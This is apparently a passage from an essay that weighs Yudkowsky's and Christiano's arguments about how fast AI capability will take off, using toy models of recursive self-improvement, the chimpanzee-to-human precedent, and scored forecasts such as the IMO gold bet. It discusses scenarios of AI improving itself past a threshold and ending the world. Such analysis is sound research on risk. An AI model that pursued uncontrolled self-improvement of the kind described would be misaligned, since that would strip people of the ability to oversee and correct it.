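Yudkowsky said this was not what he meant. He thought that training on a range of ordinary problems produces a core of ability that also works on very different problems, as the ability to make stone tools and outwit rivals also worked for building spaceships. The next section covers the evidence for this from human evolution. In 2021 he thought that neural networks mostly memorized shallow patterns from huge datasets and did not generalize much beyond them. He allowed that a next step might be more general than those networks and less general than people, but nobody had seen one. He also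 remarked that many things had seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Language models have since become far more general than GPT-3, and none has ended the world, so there is evidently some stage in between. This is only moderate evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without having reached the core of generality. He expected neural networks to make a lot of progress wherever developers could collect enormous datasets or have a system practise against itself.

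A mathematical model fits the entangled version quite well. In it, a very large number of facts have random connections between them, and a connection means that understanding one fact helps with the other. As long as the facts have fewer than one connection each on average, they form small clusters, and the largest contains almost none of the facts. When the average rises above one, a single large cluster appears.

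| Average connections per fact | Share of all facts in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost none |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

Understanding does rise sharply in this model, since an increase from 0.9 to 1.5 connections per fact takes a learner from isolated facts to understanding more than half of everything. Intermediate levels still exist, because a learner with 1.2 connections per fact understands about a third. Whether anybody sees them depends on how many connections each new system adds. If each has 5% more than the last, several systems will fall in the range where understanding rises steeply. If each has twice as many, one system may have 0.9 and the next 1.8, with none in between.

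A commenter on the transcript expected such clicks to be common. He predicted many cases in which a hundredfold increase in a model's size would change its abilities disproportionately, with at least two new examples in 2022 and at least 100 by 2030. He thought a sudden takeoff would look like an unusually large click, perhaps larger than 99% of those before it. On this view, there would be many small warnings that abilities can appear abruptly, and the danger would depend on how much larger than usual the largest clicks can be.

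### How far the next record goes

Christiano's claim that the leaders have already found the easy gains also depends on the range of gains that remain. A simple model, which neither side proposed, shows when competition makes the steps smaller. Suppose each research project produces a system whose quality is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the frontier moves only when a system beats the best so far. The average margin by which the next record beats the last depends on the distribution's tail, which is how quickly results become rarer as they get better.

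With a normal distribution, excellent results become rare very fast. With an exponential distribution, the share of projects that reach a given quality falls by the same factor with each extra point. A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. If its exponent is 3, doubling the required quality cuts the share of projects that reach it to an eighth, however high the requirement already is. The table shows the average margin by which the next record beats the current best, in standard deviations for the normal distribution and in points for the others. The exponential distribution has a mean of 1, and the Pareto distribution starts at 1.

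| Current best | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.5 |

More competitors run more projects, so the next record comes sooner with any of these distributions. With the normal distribution, about one project in 740 beats a best of 3, so the next record would take about nine months on average in a field that runs 1,000 projects a year, and less than a month in a field that runs 10,000. Competition also makes the steps smaller in this case, because the average gain shrinks as the best result rises. With the exponential distribution, the average step is 1 point however good the best system is. With the Pareto distribution, each record beats the last by 50% on average, no matter how many groups take part.

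Christiano's argument about easy gains therefore holds for thin tails but not heavy ones. AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare suggests that most technologies have fairly thin tails, though nuclear weapons seem to have come from a heavy one. Nobody has measured the tail for ideas in AI. The model also leaves out that researchers build on the best existing system instead of starting again each time, which should make small improvements easier to find.

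Competition can make a jump smaller, measured in years of earlier progress, even when the distribution of gains has a heavy tail. If ten times as many groups make the whole process run ten times faster, a 50% gain that would have equaled ten years of earlier progress equals only one, and few people would call it a discontinuity. Ability still rises by 50%, and governments would have a tenth as long to prepare for the next such gain.

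### Self-improvement as a threshold

Self-improvement could be a threshold even if no single insight matters much. Christiano argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky responds with an analogy to a nuclear chain reaction, where the neutron multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. He points out that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

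If a chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations it will have fewer than one left on average at a factor of 0.999, but about 22 million at 1.001. A 0.2% difference in the factor therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing.

For AI, the factor could be the number of further, equal improvements that each improvement leads the AI to make to itself. If the factor is 0.5, one improvement by people leads the AI to make half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. Above 1 the total has no limit, and the AI no longer needs people to start each round.

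Christiano's forecast describes the part of this range below 1. In the model, AI doubles the speed of the whole field at a factor of 0.5, well below the threshold of 1. Before the factor reaches 1, progress must also reach four times the human rate (at 0.75) and ten times (at 0.9), and anybody watching the field would notice these speedups.

Yudkowsky can accept all of this and still dispute how long it takes. If the factor rises by 0.1 a year, it reaches the threshold five years after research speed first doubles. If one new model raises it from 0.4 to 1.1, nobody sees the stages in between. He expects the mediocre system to come a month, or possibly an hour, before the great one. Developers may also speed this up. In one scenario, which he offers only as a possibility, a company has an AI that helps a little with a dozen experiments. The next generation is much better at improving AI, so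 the excited developers give it ten times the computing power, and it builds something deeply general.

Christiano's own figures also imply fast progress. After the first doubling of research speed, he said, it might take six months for AI to double it again, and then three. If every doubling took half as long as the last, research would run at 4 times the human rate after six months, 8 times after nine, and 16 times after ten and a half, and would speed up without limit before the first year was over. Physical limits would break the pattern at some point. But on this schedule, the warning Christiano expects would last only months, counted from the first doubling. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, which has a continuous surface that nobody would want to ski down. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which Alexander describes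 there, AI goes from 20% to 100% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Christiano expects the stages to occur in order because he thinks a faster process overtakes a slower one at about the moment their speeds are equal. If AI research done by people doubles the quality of AI systems in a year, an AI that could do the same in a year would already be taking over much of the work. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds. That could happen only if the slower versions never existed or nobody used them.

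AI Impacts notes that self-improvement is not strictly a discontinuity, since each round is only a little faster than the last, though very fast growth would look like one to people living through it. It argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if someone gave a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if quantitative models of the present relationships between the relevant variables predicted very fast growth.

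To test any of this, researchers have to measure the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. He had a feeling that progress was faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not say what had been faster. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how the quality of results changes when spending is held constant. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

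The share of research that AI does is a different quantity from the speed of progress. If AI entirely took over a quarter of the work and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. Taking over half the work would double the speed, and taking over three quarters would quadruple it, so the speed would grow faster than the share. If AI did all the work, people would no longer limit the pace. Time spent supervising AI lowers these estimates, while experiments that people would never have had time to run could raise them.

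## The step from chimpanzee to human as a precedent

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change can bring a large gain in generality comes from human evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly seven million years ago. The two species still have very similar genes, and their brains have largely the same parts, though a human brain is three to four times as large. Yet people have built nuclear reactors and travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools from sticks and stones.

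As a precedent for AI, the argument has four premises.

1. Only small differences in genes and anatomy separate humans from chimpanzees.
2. Those differences arose quickly by evolutionary standards, since animals have had brains for more than 500 million years.
3. The difference in what the two species can do is enormous.
4. AI developers are also searching for designs that think well, so they could come across a small change with a similarly large effect.

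If the step from chimpanzee to human was a jump in general capability, then such a jump has happened before somewhere near the human level, and people should take seriously the chance that it will happen again.

AI Impacts suggests that the jump from chimpanzee to human may have been "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". Brains grew gradually. *Australopithecus*, a human ancestor or close relative that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 for a modern human. Spread evenly over 120,000 generations of 25 years, that growth is less than a thousandth of one percent per generation. Yet after this modest amount of evolution, the species could eventually do a surprising amount.

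### Returns on brainpower

Yudkowsky developed the argument at length in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *New report*, the post announcing it, he described the central question as how much a mind gains from investment in its ability to think, and whether it can keep reinvesting the gains. He later told Christiano that in the paper he inferred from history a lower bound on the curve relating investment to ability.

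The growth of the brain provides one such bound. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the benefit of the extra ability outweighs the burden of needing more food. Suppose each additional 100 cubic centimetres adds the same burden but brings half the benefit of the previous 100. Brains grew by nine such steps. For the ninth step's benefit to match its burden, the first step's benefit must have been at least 256 times its burden, and it is hard to see why so large a gain would not have evolved earlier. Steeply falling returns therefore fit the fossil record badly, but they remain possible because tools and cooking made food easier to get, which may have made later steps less of a burden than earlier ones.

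Yudkowsky attributes some of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans to brain size, but most of it to improved software, meaning changes in how the brain works apart from its size. AI Impacts considers the possibility that size is the main relevant difference. In that case, a threefold increase turned an ape into a species that does physics, and extra computing power might do something similar for an AI. Brain size also seems to correlate with intelligence among people, and small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in abilities such as developing new theories in physics. AI Impacts finds the argument weak as it stands, partly because it has seen no quantitative account of how brain size relates to particular skills.

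Developers have already made many increases of this size. The hundredfold increase in cost from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was more than four triplings, and it did not bring human generality. Anyone who relies on brain size must therefore add that a tripling brings human generality only when the design is already as good as a chimpanzee's, in which case the design matters at least as much as the size.

### What natural selection favoured

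Christiano answers in his 2018 essay that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing ever optimized them to be useful. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and left descendants, and being slightly better at science or engineering would not have helped a chimpanzee do that. He writes that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing" but can change other metrics extremely rapidly.

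Natural selection could fail to favor even traits that would have been useful in the long run, because it does not favor a skill now for the benefits it will bring to an animal's distant descendants. Human intelligence has been extremely good for groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, and an individual gains very little by passing knowledge on to the next generation.

In technology, too, features that nobody is trying to improve change abruptly all the time. But developers will be trying to make AI useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise in small steps. AI Impacts doubts that humans were far ahead of earlier hominids in what natural selection did favour, which was the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short run.

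Christiano also writes that the prior probability of his explanation "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". Suppose intelligence does not naturally come in jumps, and let *p* be the probability that evolution, because it was selecting for other things, would still have produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If intelligence does come in jumps, the probability of such a gap is at most 1. Observing the gap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/*p*. The table shows the effect on somebody who previously thought there was a 20% chance that intelligence comes in jumps.

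| *p* | Odds multiplied by at most | 20% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 2% | 50 | 93% |

The strength of the reply therefore depends on how high *p* is. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that theories that explain away a few awkward cases often have low prior probabilities. Christiano thinks his explanation is much simpler than the idea that intelligence is unlike every other technology.

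Few would dispute that natural selection never favoured nuclear engineering. But *p* also depends on how often a trait that isn't selected for suddenly increases enormously, which is much harder to estimate. One species in millions has built a technological civilization, which suggests that such changes are rare. But only a species that has gone through such a change can ask how often they happen, so counting species doesn't settle the question.

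### A small change with a large effect

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution did not select for generality, and that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for it. He still thinks the case is informative. Building the first nuclear plant required physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor had ever practised, so selection could not have adapted humans to each of these separately. It favoured humans who were good at chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain also worked for nuclear physics.

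Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. If humans gained so many new abilities at once, there must be a way to get them by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal already suited to a chimpanzee's life. This is a claim about which designs are possible, so it does not depend on why evolution found one of them. In Yudkowsky's phrase, there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

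Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, that evolution did not pass through creatures that were 95% as general as humans and had 10% of the impact, because "that's not how the underlying cognitive technology worked". The step from chimpanzee to human gives much less support for this. Evolution produced one path to humans, under one set of selection pressures, and nobody has seen the paths that selection for usefulness would have taken. Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of confusing imagination with knowledge when he assumes that AI will develop differently. The same criticism applies to the assumption that every path would skip the same stages.

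Whether the change counts as small also depends on the starting point. Yudkowsky sketches a human mind as perception with some control over imagination, a store of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, all of which he thinks chimpanzees have, plus some ability to reflect. An engineer who had already built the rest might gain a great deal by adding reflection. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the rest, and Yudkowsky calls chimpanzees "insanely complicated" and expects people to build AGI long before they try to build anything so elaborate. A change that was small for chimpanzees could therefore be large for the AI systems developers have.

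Those systems also acquired broad, shallow skill first. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games, as less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better than one across a wide variety of problems. Human ancestors never went through a stage like that, so human evolution can't show how much such a system would gain from a deeper kind of understanding.

### Groups and language

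AI Impacts raises the possibility that humans owe their success much less to superior individual minds than to "vastly superior group intelligence", made possible by innovations such as language. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000. Most of the visible change has come since then, as people added to what earlier generations had learned.

Researchers on animal behaviour have a related idea, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to van Schaik and Burkart (2011), in *Social learning and evolution*, animals should pick up routine skills faster by learning from others than by exploring alone, so more opportunities for social learning should mean a larger repertoire of skills. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, calls the hypothesis an exciting development but points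 to a paradox, since an animal that can copy others may need less intelligence. The biologist Holekamp and the computer scientist Miikkulainen find the hypothesis of limited use because they think a good explanation should account for general intelligence in every species that has it.

The disagreement matters for AI because an ability to accumulate knowledge can begin only once. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on how much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from humans being individually smarter, and how much from a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge. If most of the gap came from individual intelligence, a still smarter machine might gain a great deal more. If most of it came from accumulation, AI may already have much of that gain in another form, because language models learn from a large part of what people have written down.

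AI could still improve on the way people accumulate knowledge. A person takes twenty years to learn what a specialist needs to know, and that knowledge is lost when they die. Developers can copy a trained system in minutes, with everything it has learned. It is unclear whether this change is as large as the one from hardly accumulating knowledge to accumulating it over thousands of years.

Culture also affects how fast the rise of humans looks. It was very fast compared with earlier evolution but took thousands of years of human history. Yudkowsky judges it on the evolutionary timescale. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which he calls an eyeblink. If the seven million years since the common ancestor with chimpanzees correspond to the seventy years since AI research began, 10,000 years correspond to a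 little over a month.

Christiano, by contrast, thinks cultural evolution would overtake biological evolution once the two were about equally fast, and he expects machines to overtake human researchers in the same way. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and Christiano did not give a date. His claim requires only that there was such a moment, but if it lasted only a few thousand years, nobody at the time would have recognized it as a warning.

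### Could chimpanzees have had culture earlier?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, divided Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether any simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second is whether AI developers will continually find the simple changes that make their systems much more capable. Christiano's argument seems to hold only if both answers are yes. Ngo put the chance of a yes at about 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, and stressed how speculative these figures were.

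He considered three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture, and gave a 40% probability to the explanation that culture is not useful until a species has good enough general and social skills. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest why. If an animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through twenty, and at 99% through a hundred. Small improvements in copying therefore make culture much more valuable, and an AI might show the same sudden increase when its other skills reach a certain level. A reader pointed out that the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly, because some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house.

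Ngo gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that simple changes would have worked but natural selection did not favour them. Talking is only useful if others listen, and they need some reason to trust the speaker. But other kinds of cooperation have overcome such problems by starting among relatives, so he was not sure that these obstacles were enough to explain this. He was persuaded by imagining people breeding chimpanzees for cultural skill for a few thousand years, which he thought might well succeed. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and need a lot of earlier mental development.

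One reader multiplied Ngo's figures and got a 15% chance that Christiano's argument is right, if both answers have to be yes. The reader wondered why Ngo had moved only slightly towards Yudkowsky. Ngo had already partly explained this by saying that the questions were hard to define and covered only a few of the considerations relevant to takeoff speed.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the question about chimpanzees had its implication backwards. If a simple change would have made them far better at culture, that would be an example of the small changes with large effects that Yudkowsky describes. Ngo explained that by a simple change he meant one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could have produced. Even so, a yes supports both Yudkowsky's claim that such changes exist and Christiano's claim that a process searching for them would have found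 them earlier, when the animals were less capable in other ways and the effect would have been smaller.

Ngo then asked whether developers would do better than evolution. For years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, most AI researchers dismissed the technology, which now dominates their field. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen an animal with culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

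Shah replied that what the search selects for matters more than how good the search is. Even if developers were as clumsy as natural selection, he would still expect gradual progress if they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. He gave the example of studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. The physics makes the algebra easier, so his skill at algebra rises sharply. A chart of only his algebra would show a jump, but it would be odd to attribute that to his having learned algebra badly, since he had been studying physics.

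Ngo's best answer is that developers may be unable to train directly for the abilities they want. They train systems on things that are easy to measure, such as predicting the next word of a text, and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. This resembles natural selection in the way that matters to Christiano's argument, because generality arises as a by-product. Companies do then choose which systems to keep, fund and sell by how useful they are, which supports Shah. But they can choose only among finished systems, so if a company makes each new system much larger than the last, selection for usefulness cannot favour the intermediate versions that nobody trained.

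### Cheetahs and investors

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the subject on 4 November 2021, in a conversation published the next year. Yudkowsky asked whether human evolution looked, at least on the surface, more like his forecast than Christiano's, since one species had won everything with no competitors. Christiano agreed that it did in how much the winner took, but said the competitors existed and were "tens of millions of years behind". That gap was reasonable by the standards of evolution and became hopeless only when culture sped everything up. Similarly, a laboratory's constant two-month lead means more as the whole field accelerates.

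Yudkowsky imagined species as companies whose investors wanted the fastest runners. The investors would have put their money into cheetahs and improved their muscles and tendons. Human ancestors were developing intelligence, but they needed a great deal of it before it made anybody faster than a cheetah. Even a thousand years ago, Yudkowsky said, humans were not the fastest creatures. Unlike natural selection, investors could copy each other's successes, but they would have copied falcons before humans. By the time intelligence made humans the fastest, the race was nearly over. Competition would not have made the growth of intelligence smooth, because nobody would have been competing on it.

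In his reply, Christiano points out an important difference between the two cases. He cares mainly about when AI can replace the people who design robots, rather than when it becomes a better robot. A fairly clever ape could not help natural selection choose which genes to keep, but an AI laboratory can immediately put a fairly clever AI to work on its own research. Even a system that is mediocre at research would therefore be extremely valuable to the laboratory, and Christiano expects such systems to exist years before any system can take over the world.

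His reply greatly weakens the cheetah story if mediocre research systems exist for long enough. Christiano asked whether the AI that can replace robot designers would come an hour or two years before the one that takes over. Yudkowsky said an hour would match what happened in evolution but was not his median estimate. He thought that if an AI could replace the designers, the world was about to end or had already ended.

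They also disagreed about whether a small amount of general intelligence is useful. Christiano thinks a brain that is good at research is also good at controlling a body. He said that a human brain in a large animal's body, perhaps after some practice, would beat the animal even without tools. Yudkowsky called this strange and wondered whether Christiano's whole view depended on it. If Christiano is right, early general systems should be useful for ordinary jobs as well as research, which would give investors a reason to fund them from the start. Christiano said he knew little about animal movement and might change his mind after talking to experts.

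### Differences between people

People's abilities vary enormously, although their brains are about the same size. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that this variation is a stronger argument for fast takeoff than the comparison with chimpanzees. The mathematician John von Neumann helped develop game theory, the atomic bomb and the modern computer, while someone of average intelligence with a similar brain would probably have done none of this.

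Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion from a scale of intelligence on which a mouse is far below any human, while the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes an argument some people make from this scale, that if the human range is narrow, an AI that reaches the bottom should soon reach the top, which would look to us like a leap. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expects AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

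He thinks his reply about natural selection also applies to differences between people, though less strongly, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees. He says that what we can infer from these differences depends on where they come from. If they come mostly from harmful mutations, they are weak evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an extreme example, in which a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon pass the level of a living one.

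Suppose people carry an average of 100 slightly harmful mutations that affect the brain, each doing equal damage, and the number varies at random with a standard deviation of 10. Somebody with 60 would be four standard deviations better than average, which is very rare, but their brain would differ from other people's only in having fewer faults. Even a brain with none of these mutations would be ten standard deviations above average, and we could learn nothing from the differences between people about how to improve on it, or how hard that would be.

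In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes this kind of explanation. He says he usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations but worries that this one leaves too much unexplained. If it is correct, it removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but the crossing could still be fast, depending on how quickly developers can fix the faults in their own systems.

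Christiano used running to estimate how long AI would take to go from the level of an ordinary person to that of von Neumann, a gap he took to be about four standard deviations. Half-marathon times have a standard deviation of a little more than 10%, so he compared this step with making a car 50% faster. Successive 50% improvements in the land speed record had taken about eight years each, much less than he expected. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industrial technology, the step would take less than a year. He reported this result even though he said the analogy now seemed to undermine his point and he no longer thought it a very good one. The analogy is a weak basis for a forecast because nobody knows whether a standard deviation of running speed corresponds to a standard deviation of intellect in any way that matters to engineers.

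### Useful designs on the way

Christiano's argument depends on intermediate systems being useful enough for somebody to pay for them. Evolution did produce intermediates, and Yudkowsky says that before evolution can produce a human, it can produce a *Homo erectus*, "which is a slightly worse human". *Homo erectus* made stone tools, spread from Africa across much of Asia, and lasted for well over a million years without building anything like a city. It is therefore a good example of a precursor with much of the technology but little of the effect. But nobody was selecting *Homo erectus* for usefulness, the way paying customers would select AI systems.

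AI Impacts draws a more specific prediction from Christiano's reply. If selection had favoured humanlike success, it should have been able to produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse. One suggestive case is *Homo floresiensis*, a small relative of modern humans from an Indonesian island. It had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, and archaeologists found stone tools near its remains. But its ancestors probably had larger brains, and nobody knows how its mind compared with ours.

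Evolution is therefore much more direct evidence about whether a very general design is possible than about what developers would find before it. Yudkowsky allows that people might build "things other than humans first", and that such things might be around for a few years. He said in 2021 that if GPT-3 counts as one, those years had already begun.

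## How the predictions and measurements have come out

Christiano and Yudkowsky made few forecasts that anyone can check. In the autumn of 2021 Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people who expected gradual progress, when Yudkowsky hadn't predicted anything different himself. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, which led to one well-defined bet, on a mathematics competition, and several looser forecasts.

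### Why a bet was hard to find

In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky describes his own forecast as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Christiano's forecast is that growth continues smoothly until it ends the world smoothly. Both would predict the next few years by extending existing trends in a straight line, so they expected much the same things over that period.

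The event that would most clearly distinguish the two views would also come last. Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end. Yudkowsky thought such growth unlikely, but he could win only if the world ended without it. Christiano later gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would collect once the end seemed too close for four such years to happen first. Christiano admitted that these terms were "kind of unsatisfying".

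Christiano also proposed betting on a batch of unlikely events, each of which he might give a 5% chance and Yudkowsky 20%. If none of five such events happened, that result would be about 2.4 times as likely under Christiano's probabilities as under Yudkowsky's. If exactly one happened, it would be about twice as likely under Yudkowsky's. Ten or twenty such bets would have given substantial evidence about whose expectations were more accurate. But Yudkowsky would have had to name the events, and he found it hard to name anything he was confident about that Christiano doubted.

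Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to agree on a bet about Codex. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast of steady growth. Christiano declined because only a big jump in value would surprise him, not a failure to earn money. The bet needed a revenue figure for Codex to beat, and they never chose one.

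Christiano made most of the specific forecasts, so most of the clear misses are his. Someone who expects the future to be hard to predict is seldom badly wrong, but also gets little credit when ordinary things happen.

### Coding tools, chips and adoption

Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly reach "some starting point <$10M/year" and then double every year. If it started at $10 million in 2022, it would reach $20 million in 2023, $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026.

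Revenue grew much faster than forecast. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, originally ran on Codex. In October 2023, Microsoft told investors that Copilot had more than a million paying users. The cheapest plan cost $100 a year, so Copilot was probably earning at least $100 million a year, about five times the forecast. Anthropic announced that its own coding tool, Claude Code, had reached a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025. Claude Code alone was therefore earning more than twelve times Christiano's figure for the whole of Codex, more than three and a half years ahead of his schedule.

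A company's total revenue is a better test of whether revenue jumped than sales of a single new product, which always start at zero. Claude Code, for example, went from nothing to $1 billion in six months. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), and the Business Times (August 2026) reported that it had passed $40 billion. In both periods it doubled roughly every seven months. Christiano was right that revenue would follow a fairly regular exponential curve, but he badly underestimated how steep it would be. The growth also fits Yudkowsky's remark that a lightly regulated product such as Codex was the most likely place for a big rise in income, but he gets little credit because he did not forecast one.

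Christiano's main prediction about hardware was that "nvidia can't maintain that markup", which he had put at tenfold. Nvidia doesn't report a markup for AI chips alone, but it reports its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making what it sold. That margin rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% in the year that ended in January 2025. On average, then, Nvidia's prices went from about 2.9 times cost to 4 times cost while demand for the chips grew rapidly. Christiano was wrong about the first several years after his prediction, but he may yet be right about an eventual move away from Nvidia, since Google has now found large outside customers for its own AI chips, including Anthropic. Yudkowsky said he had no counterprediction, so he gets no credit for Christiano's error.

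Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about how widely people would use AI. He said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could "perhaps" see neural networks becoming as ubiquitous as computers were in 1995 or 2005. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. He was also wrong about the scale of investment in AI.

When Yudkowsky asked what Christiano meant by things getting "crazy" before the end, Christiano described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip production, and soaring company valuations. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to invest $195–205 billion that year. Much of the computing power this buys serves customers rather than research, so only part of Christiano's description has come true. His description is still much closer to what happened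 in 2026 than Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would stay economically small.

### The mathematics bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) reports that Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal there between 2022 and 2025, and Christiano gave 8%.

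In November 2021 Christiano had started much lower. He gave an AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024, then less than 4% by the end of 2025, and thought the challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess was that in five years automated solvers would manage only 10% of the problems on the contest's shortlist, excluding geometry and one kind of inequality that is easy for computers. He raised his estimate to 8% after seeing that four correct solutions had sometimes been enough for gold in recent contests, because an AI would have four attempts and one lucky set of problems might suffice. He kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, because he was more confident that truly difficult problems were out of reach.

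A commenter reported that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus shared his doubts, also giving about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Christiano thought most people working in deep learning would give a chance above 16%, which made him uneasy about the bet.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Math Olympiad problems, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems where human contestants have a few hours. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, enough for gold, after solving five of the six problems. The bet was also followed by a market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The terms caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025", and Christiano asked in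 a clarification there that the question count only an AI built before the contest. According to a comment on his 2022 post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

His forecast about the hardest problem held up, but only because of how he had defined it. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024. DeepMind's AI solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved, but it did not solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither company's AI solved it.

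Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. That is one bit of evidence, which is not much. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. A reader who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight, based on one question that neither man had studied closely. One commenter thought even that update was far too large.

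Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit the pace of progress, rather than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". He also said it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer.

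That last caveat has not held up well. In 2021 both men were thinking of specialised theorem provers, but the 2025 medals came from general language models. A comment on Redwood Research's blog quotes OpenAI's announcement, which describes its system as "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system". The medals therefore came from the most crowded and expensive part of AI, where Christiano's argument is supposed to apply.

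The gold medal followed several intermediate results. By February 2022 OpenAI had a program that could solve two past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. By early 2024 researchers had systems that solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist. A silver-medal score came next, and then two rivals reached the same gold-medal score in the same month. Christiano was wrong about the date, but the intermediate systems his argument requires did exist, and their makers published the results. Yudkowsky made the better guess about how it would happen. He suspected that progress in theorem proving required a new method as well as more money. He had imagined "shocking headlines" in 2023 and the challenge being met in 2024, about a year before it was.

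### Crossing the human range

Christiano expected AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", but he never said how long "slowly" was, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The speed also depends greatly on the task.

Progress took years in both driving and coding. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020. In 2021 Christiano called Codex "still not useful". By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In between, programmers used many assistants that were better than nothing but worse than a colleague, much as Christiano had predicted.

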